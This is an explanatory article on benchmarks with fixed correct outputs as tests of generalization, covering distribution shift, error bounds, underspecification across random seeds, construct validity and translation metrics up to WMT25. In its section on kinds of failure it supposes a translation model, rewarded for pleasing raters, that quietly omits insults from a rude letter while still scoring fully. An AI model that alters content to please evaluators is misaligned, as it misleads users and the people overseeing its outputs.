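# Benchmarks with fixed correct outputs as tests of generalization in learned systems

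## What these benchmarks are and what generalization means

In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of test inputs and a rule for scoring a model's outputs. Many are *fixed-output benchmarks*, in which anyone can check an output against a known answer, a set of acceptable answers, or a stated test. The output might be a translated sentence, the result of a sum, or a program that must pass certain tests. Researchers use these benchmarks to rank models and to study *generalization*, which is roughly whether a model can apply what it learned from its training examples to new cases.

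### Training data, test data and distribution shift

A translation system learns from pairs, for instance an English sentence and the French sentence that a human translator wrote for it. The human-made output is the *reference*. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, defines a task as a set of possible inputs, a set of admissible outputs, and a probability distribution $p(x, y)$, which in this case gives high probability to pairs that really are translations of each other. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$, the numbers that fix its behaviour, until its average error on the $n$ training pairs is small:

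$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_\theta(x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the model's output for $x_i$ is from the reference $y_i$. The builders actually want a small average error over all of $p$, but nobody can compute that average because nobody has all the pairs.

A small error on the training pairs is weak evidence of generalization by itself, because a model could achieve it by memorizing them. So researchers hold some pairs back and test the model on those. They usually split the data at random, which makes both parts samples from the same *training distribution*, meaning the kinds of input the training data came from and how often each kind occurs. Statisticians call such samples independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., and a test on the held-out part is an *in-distribution* test.

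For decades, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds translation systems and language models, mostly asked for no more than this. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) recounts that models scored between 60 and 70 on GLUE, a suite of English language-understanding tests, at its release in 2018 and above 90 less than a year later. Meanwhile, many studies found models with excellent in-distribution scores that failed when the topic, the sentence length or the wording of the task changed.

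A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training distribution and the inputs on which people test or use the model, and a test across such a difference is an *out-of-distribution* test. Michel's example is a translation system that learned mostly from news articles and now has to translate social media comments. A person would call this the same task, but the language is much less formal. He also warns that the definition alone is too broad to be useful. In a yes/no task, a new distribution could flip every right answer, and it would be unreasonable to blame a model for failing there. An out-of-distribution test is fair only if the training data gave the model some way to get the new cases right. Even then, *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the mathematical theories of learning mostly cover the i.i.d. case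 and offer no general guarantee outside it.

The two kinds of test are hard to tell apart for large language models. Developers train these models on huge crawls of the web, so an outside evaluator often cannot tell whether a test input is new to the model. The training data may contain the test items or close copies of them, which researchers call *contamination*. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* compares this to an exam in which the worse student may have crammed better.

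### Three grades of fixed output

Benchmarks differ in how strictly they fix the correct output. In the strictest, each input has a single right answer. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, an artificial command language in which the only correct output for "jump thrice" is the action sequence JUMP JUMP JUMP. A program can score this by exact match, which counts an output as correct only if it is identical to the answer.

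When outputs are ordinary text, exact match can mistake a difference in format for a wrong answer. For example, GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems, uses exact match. If the answer key has "18" and the model writes "eighteen dollars", a crude matcher marks the answer wrong even though the arithmetic is right. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 21.1% require structured output formats such as JSON, which can themselves be hard for models to produce. They recommend that benchmark builders test formatting separately.

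Translation allows more than one correct output. If the reference for the French sentence "Il pleut des cordes" is "It is pouring", then "It's raining hard" and "It's bucketing down" are also right, but exact match would reject both. The scorer therefore needs a *metric* (a rule that turns outputs into a score) that gives credit for closeness to the reference. Any such metric can penalize a good translation that uses different words, or reward a bad one that looks similar to the reference.

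Programming benchmarks check programs by running fixed tests, so many different programs can be correct. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the test checks that it returns 9 for the list 3, 9, 2. Two correct programs can both pass even if they have no lines in common. But a program that always returns the second item also passes. A second test with the list 7, 1, 4 would catch this error, so how strongly a pass indicates a correct program depends on the tests. Translation researchers can use the same approach by writing a *verification rule* for a single test sentence, such as that the output must contain a negation.

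All these tasks are attractive partly because they are cheap to score. A program can score thousands of outputs in the time a bilingual reader needs for a few, and another laboratory can rerun the scoring and get the same number. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching at least in part, and 40.7% used it alone. Only 13.0% used human ratings, and 17.1% used a language model as a judge.

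The other attraction, which matters more for the study of generalization, is that researchers can identify a failure without making any judgement about values. Bean and colleagues found that 47.8% of the benchmarks that define what they measure use a contested definition, and they give "harmlessness" as an example. Two researchers who disagree about harmlessness will still agree that JUMP JUMP is the wrong output for "jump thrice".

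The agreement does not show whether the task represents a broader ability. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for how far a test score is evidence about the ability the test is meant to measure. Only 53.4% of the articles in the review presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This is weak support for a practice that *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes as the dominant way of evaluating machine learning models.

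Benchmarks may still be good for ranking models. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, the order of models on ImageNet, the image-classification benchmark of the 2010s, carried over surprisingly well to other datasets, but their accuracy figures did not. The ranking is therefore enough for choosing between two models, but not for knowing whether the chosen model will work on new inputs.

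### A taxonomy of generalization tests

Experiments described as tests of generalization can have almost nothing in common, so Hupkes and colleagues classify them along five axes. All five apply to a translation test that Michel and Neubig published in 2018. They collected noisy comments from an internet platform and gave them to systems trained on cleaner text, such as news and parliamentary proceedings.

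Hupkes and colleagues class the motivation for this test as practical, because it checks whether people can use the system on such text. Someone could run the same experiment for a cognitive reason, to see whether the model copes with typing errors as human readers do. They could also run it for an intrinsic reason, to see whether the model learned to translate or only to translate news, or for fairness, to see whose dialect it garbles. What a bad score means depends on the motivation. A system that fails on slang may still be usable in a parliament, but the failure counts against the claim that it learned to translate in general.

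**Type of generalization.** The move from news to internet comments is generalization across domains, where a domain is, loosely, a body of text with its own topics and style. The taxonomy has five other types:

- *Compositional generalization* is the handling of new combinations of parts that the model saw separately in training. Verna Dankers, Elia Bruni and Hupkes used translation to study it in 2022.
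- Structural generalization concerns grammatical form. A translation test might ask whether the French output keeps its agreements right in sentence patterns that were absent from training.
- Generalization across languages includes the question of how a multilingual translation system changes as its builders add languages.
- Generalization across tasks would be at stake if the same system had to summarize as well.
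- Robustness, in this taxonomy, means not depending on accidental regularities that the data collection left behind.

**Type of shift.** This axis has some mathematics. One can write the distribution of inputs and outputs as

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

where $p(x)$ describes which inputs turn up and $p(y \mid x)$ which outputs are right for a given input. If only $p(x)$ changes, the shift is a *covariate shift*: the sentences are different, but each would have had the same translation before. The move from news to comments usually counts as one. If only $p(y \mid x)$ changes, Hupkes and colleagues speak of *label shift*. Their example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. A French translator would need a different verb in each. In a *full shift* both parts change, as when a system has to take on a new language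 pair.

Papers use these names differently. Michel uses "label shift" for a change in how often each output occurs, $p(y)$, and calls a change in $p(y \mid x)$ "concept shift". The distinctions are also harder to draw in real data than in theory. Hupkes and colleagues concede that it is usually impossible to estimate the actual difference between two natural distributions, and a change of domain can easily bring both kinds of change at once. They add a category for experiments with several shifts, and another, *assumed shift*, for experiments whose authors claim a difference between training and test data but neither verify it nor support it with earlier work.

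The shift between training and test data can occur naturally, as it does between news text and Michel and Neubig's comments. Experimenters can also create a shift by dividing one natural corpus, as Raunak and colleagues did in 2020 when they put the longer sentences of translation corpora into the test set. Or they can write one part themselves and leave the other natural. This is often how people make *challenge sets*, whose items are written or selected because systems are expected to fail on them. Experimenters can also generate all the data, as Lake and Baroni did with SCAN. Each successive approach gives experimenters more control but uses data less like the text that people actually want translated.

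Developers now often train a model in stages, with *pretraining* on a large general corpus and then *fine-tuning* on data for the task, before testing it. Where the shift occurs in this process determines which part of it could be at fault when a result is bad. In the news-to-comments experiment, the shift lies between training and test data. In 2016, Freitag and Al-Onaizan studied how well an existing translation model adapted to new domains, so the shift lies between the earlier and later training. When someone prompts a general language model to translate with no further training, the shift lies between pretraining and test. A shift can also lie inside fine-tuning, between its training and test data, or in several places at once.

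Hupkes and colleagues then applied the scheme to published work. The preprint covers 449 papers with 619 experiments, and the journal version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), classifies over 700 experiments. The figures that follow come from the preprint.

Most of the studies had practical motivations by far, and 3% were motivated by fairness. More than 30% looked at generalization across domains. The vast majority considered covariate shift, which current methods handle most easily. Almost half relied on naturally occurring shifts, and only 11% used fully generated data. Most experiments placed the shift between training and test data, with or without an earlier pretraining stage.

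Researchers tested compositional generalization mostly on fully generated data, yet the reason they gave most often was practical. Over 20% of practically motivated studies used artificially divided or fully generated data. Whether such results transfer to natural text is an empirical question, and Hupkes and colleagues knew of very few studies that had compared the two directly. They also found that the share of assumed shifts was rising, mostly in studies that tested a pretrained model directly. They suspected this was due to the growth of large training corpora that outsiders cannot inspect.

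These percentages show what researchers chose to test, not how often models fail. The reviewers selected papers from the ACL Anthology, the archive of computational linguistics, that had some form of "generalisation" or "generalise" in the title or abstract. Work on fairness or on transfer between languages often uses other words, so the search may have undercounted both.

### Kinds of failure

Wrong outputs can reflect quite different problems. In a *capability failure*, the model becomes incompetent on the new inputs, as when the news-trained system meets slang and produces garbage. A *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere, like the program that returned the second item of the list. The term describes what the model learned, so a shortcut may well cause a capability failure. A *rare catastrophic error* happens infrequently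 but does serious harm. Michel cites a system that translated "good morning" as "attack them" because of a dialect variation, and one such sentence among thousands would barely move an average score. In *goal misgeneralization*, the model stays competent on the new inputs but pursues something other than what its developers intended. For example, a translation model might be rewarded in training for pleasing its raters, who mostly liked accurate translations. Given a rude letter, it might then produce fluent French with the insults left out, and a test that measures only skill would give it full marks.

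## Theory: what a test score can and cannot establish

Suppose a translation model gets 970 of 1,000 test sentences right. Its 3% error rate on those sentences is an estimate of its error rate over all the sentences that could have appeared in the test. If the testers drew the sentences at random from some distribution, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{0.03 \times 0.97 / 1000}$, or about half a percentage point, so the true rate probably lies between 2% and 4%. It is much harder to determine whether the estimate holds for any other distribution.

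### What a perfect score leaves open

For a model that made no errors at all, this formula gives a standard error of zero, which is absurd. A better approach is to ask how bad the model could be and still get a perfect score. If its true failure rate is $r$, it gets through $n$ independent items without a failure with probability $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on $r$ with 95% confidence:

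$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 items the bound is about 0.3%. A model with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. Statisticians call the approximation $3/n$ the rule of three, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

A failure rate of 0.3% is small for one user but large for a popular service, because the expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends this calculation for safety tests. A translator with a perfect score on 1,000 sentences could still get about 3,000 wrong in a million drawn from the same distribution, or none, and the test cannot distinguish these cases.

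Ruling out rarer failures takes many more items. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that a tester needs about 2,995 items without an error to bring the bound below 1 in 1,000. Smaller tests will often miss such failures. StrongREJECT is a set of 313 prompts for checking whether models refuse harmful requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that a model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts would have a 73.1% chance of giving no harmful answers on this test. If a system mistranslates one sentence in 10,000, a 1,000-sentence test would miss the error about nine times out of ten. Random tests are therefore a poor way to look for rare catastrophic errors.

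The calculation also assumes that the items are independent. A thousand sentences from fifty news articles are not, because a model that handles an article's vocabulary in one sentence will probably handle it in the next. The effective number of items is then smaller than 1,000, and the true bound is looser.

Testers may also worry about kinds of failure they haven't seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives upper bounds on the probability that the next case will show a new kind of failure. To check these bounds, the paper treats 4,961 recorded sessions from the SWE-Chat dataset as the entire population and simulates 1,000 evaluations with 3,000 random draws each. Knowing the whole population makes it possible to compute the exact probability of an unseen kind and compare it with the bound. The number of kinds seen exactly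 once is useful here, because if it is large, there are probably more kinds that haven't turned up yet.

All these bounds assume that future inputs come from the distribution the testers sampled. If the 1,000 sentences came from parliamentary proceedings, the 0.3% bound applies only to such proceedings, and the test gives no bound below 100% for chat messages.

### Error under a distribution shift

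A guarantee for a new distribution needs some assumption about how it relates to the old one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out a guarantee of this kind for yes/no tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam. They call the distribution that supplied the training data the source, $S$, and the new one the target, $T$. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of rules that the training method can choose from, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ the error rates of a rule $h$ on each distribution. Then for every rule in $\mathcal{H}$:

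$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

(The full theorem has one more term, for the error in estimating $d$ from a finite sample. It shrinks as the sample grows.)

**Source error**, $\varepsilon_S(h)$, is what an ordinary in-distribution test estimates.

**Divergence**, $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)$, compares how often two rules in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. It is twice the largest gap between these two frequencies over all pairs of rules in $\mathcal{H}$. If the divergence is small, two rules that nearly always agree on the source cannot disagree much more often on the target.

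Estimating the divergence requires inputs from both distributions but no answers. One trains a classifier to guess which distribution each input came from. If its error rate on an equal mixture is $\epsilon$, Michel gives the estimate as $2(1-2\epsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Strictly, the classifier should be the best one in a set that depends on $\mathcal{H}$, but finding it is usually intractable, so people train an ordinary classifier and accept an approximation.

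The resulting guarantee is often useless. Suppose the classifier can tell emails at one company from emails at another with 10% error. The estimated divergence is then 1.6, half of which is 0.8. A spam filter with 5% error at the first company is therefore guaranteed an error of at most 85% plus $\lambda$ at the second, whereas flipping a coin would give 50%. The filter may still work perfectly well there. The divergence estimate seems more useful as a warning sign than as a guarantee. Michel notes that researchers have made relatively little use of these measures in language processing, but that comparisons in 2019 and 2021 found the classifier-based estimate competitive at predicting how far performance drops in a new domain.

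**The joint error**, $\lambda$, is the combined error of the best single rule for both distributions:

$$\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big[\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)\big]$$

The proof shows why this term is needed. It compares $h$ with the best joint rule, $h^*$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of the divergence, their disagreement on the target is at most their disagreement on the source plus half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound, where $\lambda$ is the sum of $h^*$'s errors on the source and the target.

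Nobody can measure $\lambda$ without answers from the target, because $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is a comparison with those answers. Suppose a yes/no task has two possible targets, both with exactly the same inputs as the source. The first keeps all the right answers, and the second flips them, as in Michel's case. A model that was perfect on the source has 0% error on the first target and 100% on the second, and $\lambda$ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The source error and the divergence are zero in both cases, and no amount of unlabelled data would show which target the model faces.

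Ben-David and colleagues intend their theory for cases where some rule works well in both domains. They say that if no such rule exists, one cannot hope to find a good target rule by training on the source alone. The assumption is mostly reasonable for translation when the move is from news to internet comments, since a good human translator can handle both. It is less safe for the reviews of software and mascara, where a system that is given only "it doesn't run" must get one of them wrong.

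The theorem covers yes/no answers, but translations are more complex. *Domain Adaptation* builds on an earlier version of the work and derives similar bounds for a wide family of other error measures. In practice, though, a tester who can get 1,000 reference translations from the new domain can test the model there, and the ordinary sampling bound applies again.

### Rules that agree on every test item

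A large divergence means that two rules can agree on nearly all source inputs and still disagree on many target inputs. For example, suppose someone trains a system to translate short English phrases into French, and the only adjectives in the data are colours. Rule A always puts the adjective after the noun, while Rule B does this only for colours and puts every other adjective before the noun.

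| English phrase | Correct French | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| red car (training) | voiture rouge | voiture rouge | voiture rouge |
| black cat (training) | chat noir | chat noir | chat noir |
| white wall (training) | mur blanc | mur blanc | mur blanc |
| green door (test) | porte verte | porte verte | porte verte |
| small car (new) | petite voiture | voiture petite | petite voiture |
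| electric car (new) | voiture électrique | voiture électrique | électrique voiture |

Both rules score perfectly in training and on the test. They disagree about "small car", where Rule B is right, and about "electric car", where Rule A is right, so neither is the actual rule of French. Testing more colour phrases would not show that either rule is wrong.

In any task, the correct answers for some inputs do not by themselves determine the answers for the rest, a problem philosophers call *underdetermination*. If a yes/no task has $N$ possible inputs and the data fix the answers to $n$ of them, then $2^{N-n}$ functions fit the data perfectly. With 20 inputs and 15 known answers, there are 32 such functions, and on each unseen input exactly half of them give "yes". So a perfect fit to the known answers is no evidence, by itself, about any particular unseen one. Goal misgeneralization can go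 undetected by a test for the same reason.

This is consistent with the sampling bound. If one in ten of the phrases people used had a non-colour adjective, a random test of 1,000 phrases would contain about a hundred of them, and Rules A and B would get different scores. Underdetermination is a serious problem for inputs that are rare or absent in the test distribution.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

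The table shows that such rules exist, but real training methods might settle on the same one every time. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues tested this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a transmission rate of 0.7 with two infectious days. The two curves look the same at first, but in the model about 30% of the population is infected at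 the peak in the ten-day case and less than 5% in the two-day case.

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same neural network many times, changing only the *random seed*, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the parameters' starting values. They ran *stress tests*, which probe behaviour that the standard test does not cover. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, averaged 75.9% on ImageNet with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's standard score correlated only weakly with its stress-test score, so choosing the copy with the best standard score would not reliably give the most robust one.

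In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the pretrained language model BERT 100 times to classify whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the models on sentence pairs in which the subject and object swap places. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the same words occur will predict that it does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

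Some of the variation between seeds is luck with the test items. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 runs of fine-tuning the smaller version of BERT to recognize paraphrases. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs, but the estimated figure over the whole distribution was only 0.21 points. For the larger version the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of that variation was real. Such luck cannot explain a range from 0% to 66%. It is also too small to explain the variation on the pixelated images, because with ImageNet's 50,000 test images, independent random errors would produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points. Luck is a more serious worry in another of D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, where ten copies of an eye-disease classifier varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera, because that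 test had only 287 images. The difference in variation was still statistically significant ($p = 0.007$), though with ten copies the result is less secure than the others.

### The reply from inductive bias

A good reply to the counting argument is that it treats all $2^{N-n}$ functions alike, while training methods do not. Every method has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to arrive at some functions rather than others that fit the data just as well. If a method's bias reliably leads it to the intended function, the number of wrong functions that also fit the data doesn't matter.

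The seed experiments partly support this. McCoy and colleagues found reasonably consistent results on five of the six main categories in their out-of-distribution test, and large variation only in the sixth. They also describe a 2018 experiment in which they trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on artificial data that fitted two different rules. Some types learned the same rule in every run. Within other types, some copies strongly favored one rule and some the other. So the bias was strong enough to determine the rule for some types of network but not for others, and one could only find out which by running them.

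A consistent bias can also hurt performance across seeds. All fifty image classifiers did far worse on pixelated images, with an average drop of 56 points, while the standard deviation between seeds was only 2.4 points. Most of this failure comes from the training setup, and another seed would not have fixed it.

BERT's behaviour on swapped sentences seems to be a different case. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts a finding by Juneja and colleagues that, among the same 100 models, those that used grammar and those that mostly matched words lay in separate basins. These are regions of parameter settings with low training error, separated by settings with higher error. If that is right, each training run reached one of two kinds of solution, and arbitrary details of training decided which.

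Comparing models trained with different random seeds can help explain a failure. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification, in which the training data leave the choice of rule open, with *structural* failure, in which the data favor the wrong rule. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training images, so the most accurate model for those images had to use them, and retraining with a new seed would not help. If the runs differ widely, the problem is underspecification. If they all fail alike, the cause could be the data or the method's bias, and telling these apart takes a further experiment. Testing a single trained model cannot show whether other runs would fail in the same way.

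The theory implies that an in-distribution score cannot establish whether a model generalizes well or badly. To find out, researchers have to test models on inputs where the candidate rules give different answers, preferably over several training runs.

### Construct validity

People usually want more from a benchmark than evidence of how a model will perform on other inputs for the same task. They take a high score on a set of mathematics problems to mean that the model is good at mathematics. This inference requires construct validity, which means that the test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Construct validity is hard to establish here because nobody can observe the ability directly.

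Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains two requirements that psychologists have used since the 1950s. *Convergent validity* means tests of the same ability give similar results, so models that do well on one mathematics benchmark should tend to do well on another. *Discriminant validity* means tests of different abilities agree less. If mathematics scores predicted geography scores as well as they predicted other mathematics scores, the benchmarks would be measuring something more general than mathematics.

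Psychologists usually check this with a *latent factor model*:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ is a list of one model's benchmark scores, and $f$ is a shorter list of its hidden abilities, the *factors*. $L$ is a table of numbers for how much each score depends on each ability, and $e$ is error specific to each benchmark, caused for example by confusing wording. Researchers fit $L$ to the scores of many models and check whether the benchmarks group as their names suggest.

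Language models complicate this because they vary enormously in size, and bigger ones tend to be better at everything. Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64 before correcting for size and 0.48 after. Using an ordinary factor model, Kearns found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the subtasks' shared variation and increased with the number of parameters. Kearns suspected that this factor was largely a stand-in for size.

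Kearns's alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, lets size influence the abilities explicitly and uses an S-shaped curve to relate abilities to scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns counts this as an advantage over ordinary factor models. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size gave almost the same factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore seems to account for most of the change, which makes it less clear that the dominant factor only reflected size.

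Kearns also checked whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a subtask left out of the analysis. For each subtask, Kearns fitted the prediction to the lowest 80% of scores and used it to predict the top 20%. The structured model had a lower error than an existing method on 12 of the 19 subtasks, with an average squared error of 1.156 against 1.473. The difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.637$), and about 70% of it came from one subtask about ordering events in time.

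This is a reasonable start, but modest evidence that the factors are real abilities. Kearns points out that the models people choose to release may not be representative of any wider population. The subtasks also came from one collection and all used multiple choice, so a factor could partly reflect skill at multiple-choice questions. A stronger test would be whether the same factors predict performance on tasks with a different format, such as writing a translation.

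## How translations are scored, and what the scores miss

Most sentences have several correct translations, like the French one about heavy rain, and the number grows quickly with length. If five parts of a sentence can each be translated correctly in three ways, the sentence has $3^5 = 243$ correct translations, but a test set usually includes only one of them as the reference. Scoring methods differ mainly in how they treat the other 242.

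### Counting matching words and characters

*BLEU*, which researchers at IBM introduced in 2002, counts the *n-grams* (runs of $n$ consecutive words) that a translation shares with the reference. Let $p_n$ be the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as the reference contains it, so a system gains little by writing "the the the". BLEU multiplies the geometric mean of the first four of these precisions by a *brevity penalty*, BP:

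$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c < r \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the translation in words and $r$ is the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a system could score well by writing only the few words most likely to match.

Suppose the French sentence is "Le médecin a dit au patient de ne pas prendre le médicament avant les repas", and the reference translation is "The doctor told the patient not to take the medicine before meals". One system writes "The physician warned the patient against taking the medicine before eating", which preserves the meaning. Another writes "The doctor told the patient to take the medicine before meals", which is fluent but dangerous because it omits "not".

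| | Correct paraphrase | Mistranslation |
|---|---|---|
| Single words that match | 6 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Two-word runs | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Three-word runs | 1 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Four-word runs | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.74 |
| chrF | 0.50 | 0.92 |

Both translations have 11 words against the reference's 12, so the brevity penalty is $e^{1-12/11} \approx 0.913$ for each. The mistranslation gets

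$$0.913 \times \left(1 \times \tfrac{9}{10} \times \tfrac{7}{9} \times \tfrac{5}{8}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.74$$

The paraphrase scores zero because a geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero. This is a slightly unfair test of BLEU, which was designed for whole test sets. There, matches are added up over all sentences before dividing, so a zero is rare. For single sentences, software usually replaces the zero with a small value. Counting half a match instead of none gives the paraphrase 0.17, still far below the mistranslation's score.

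*chrF* does something similar with runs of one to six characters. It computes the share of the translation's runs that occur in the reference (precision, $P$) and the share of the reference's runs that occur in the translation (recall, $R$), averages each over the six lengths, and combines them:

$$\text{chrF} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

The usual choice is $\beta = 2$, which gives recall more weight. chrF gives partial credit for "medicines" where the reference has "medicine", which helps in languages with many word endings. A variant, chrF++, also compares single words and word pairs. As the table shows for lower-case text without spaces or punctuation, the missing "not" also lowers the chrF score only slightly.

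### Learned metrics and language models as judges

A learned metric can give credit for "physician". Its developers use translations that people have rated to train a model to predict each rating from the source text, the translation and the reference, for example by minimizing the average squared difference between prediction and rating. *COMET* is a family of such metrics, including the later XCOMET. Several are built on XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on text in about a hundred languages. *MetricX*, from Google, predicts how serious the errors are, so a lower number is better (WMT's tables put a minus sign in front of it). Some learned metrics, such as CometKiwi, compare the translation only with the source and need no reference, which researchers call *quality estimation*.

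Since about 2023, researchers have also prompted general language models to score translations. In GEMBA-ESA, a model such as GPT-4.1 lists a translation's errors and then gives the translation a score. Other methods compare translations. For example, *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) has a model choose the better of two candidates, instructing it to ignore their order and length. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report in *CompactQE* that even open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters agreed with human judgments of whole systems' quality better than traditional neural metrics did.

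### People marking errors

All these metrics are meant to predict human judgement, which researchers collect in several ways. Under *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), professional translators mark each stretch of text that contains an error and give the error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. The score is a weighted sum of the errors. With one common set of weights, a translation loses 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, so the translation with the missing "not" would lose 5 points and the paraphrase would lose none.

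Under *Error Span Annotation* (ESA), people mark errors as minor or major and then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves. ESA combines MQM with the older *direct assessment*, in which, according to *Remedy* (2025), crowd workers give an overall rating on the same scale. Marking the errors first should make the final score less arbitrary.

The reliability of human scores depends on who gives them. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) collected MQM annotations for ten leading sets of translations (some by humans) in each of two language directions, along with ratings from professionals and crowd workers. Some automatic metrics were more accurate than the crowd workers. By then, poor human evaluation had already led to false claims that machines translated as well as people.

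### The 2025 WMT competition

WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs a yearly competition that lets researchers compare these methods on the same translations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems and 30 language pairs. Participants submitted 36 of the systems, and the organizers added 24 language models and online services. People scored the output for about half of the language pairs, using MQM for two and ESA for the rest.

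Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) ranked the systems automatically in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. For most language pairs, they put five scores on a common scale and averaged them: MetricX, XCOMET, CometKiwi, and GEMBA-ESA with two judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had shown that the learned metrics work, they used only chrF++. They warned that the ranking might favor systems that had used metrics to choose among their own outputs.

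Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, came first in this ranking for every pair except English to Bhojpuri. The human ranking was quite different. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first or statistically tied for first among the machine systems in 14 of the 16 pairs that people scored, and Kocmi and colleagues describe Shy's human results as considerably lower than those of the top systems. The size of the gap depends a lot on the language, as these ESA results for translation from English show:

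| Target language | Shy's automatic rank | Shy's rank by people | Shy's human score | Best machine system's human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 1 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |
| Bhojpuri | 21 | 19 | 1.7 | 94.9 |

(A range such as 1–4 means that the statistical test could not separate the system from its neighbours. The human rankings also include the human translation as an entrant, where there was one.)

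In 8 of the 14 pairs with ESA scores, Shy was within 4 points of the best machine system, which is impressive for a small model. People also rated it the best system in its size class for 10 pairs. So the metrics correctly identified Shy as a good system but wrongly ranked it first. They also failed to show that its Egyptian Arabic translations were nearly worthless to the people who scored them.

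The human translations used as references reached the winning cluster, the top group that the statistical test separates from the rest, in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had them. In English to Chinese, ten systems scored above the human translation. Kocmi and colleagues mention annotators' stylistic preferences as a possible reason, and note that these translations do not get the editing a published book would. Whatever the reason, when a system's translation is better than the reference, a metric that measures closeness to the reference will lower its score for the difference.

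### How optimizing for a metric inflates the score

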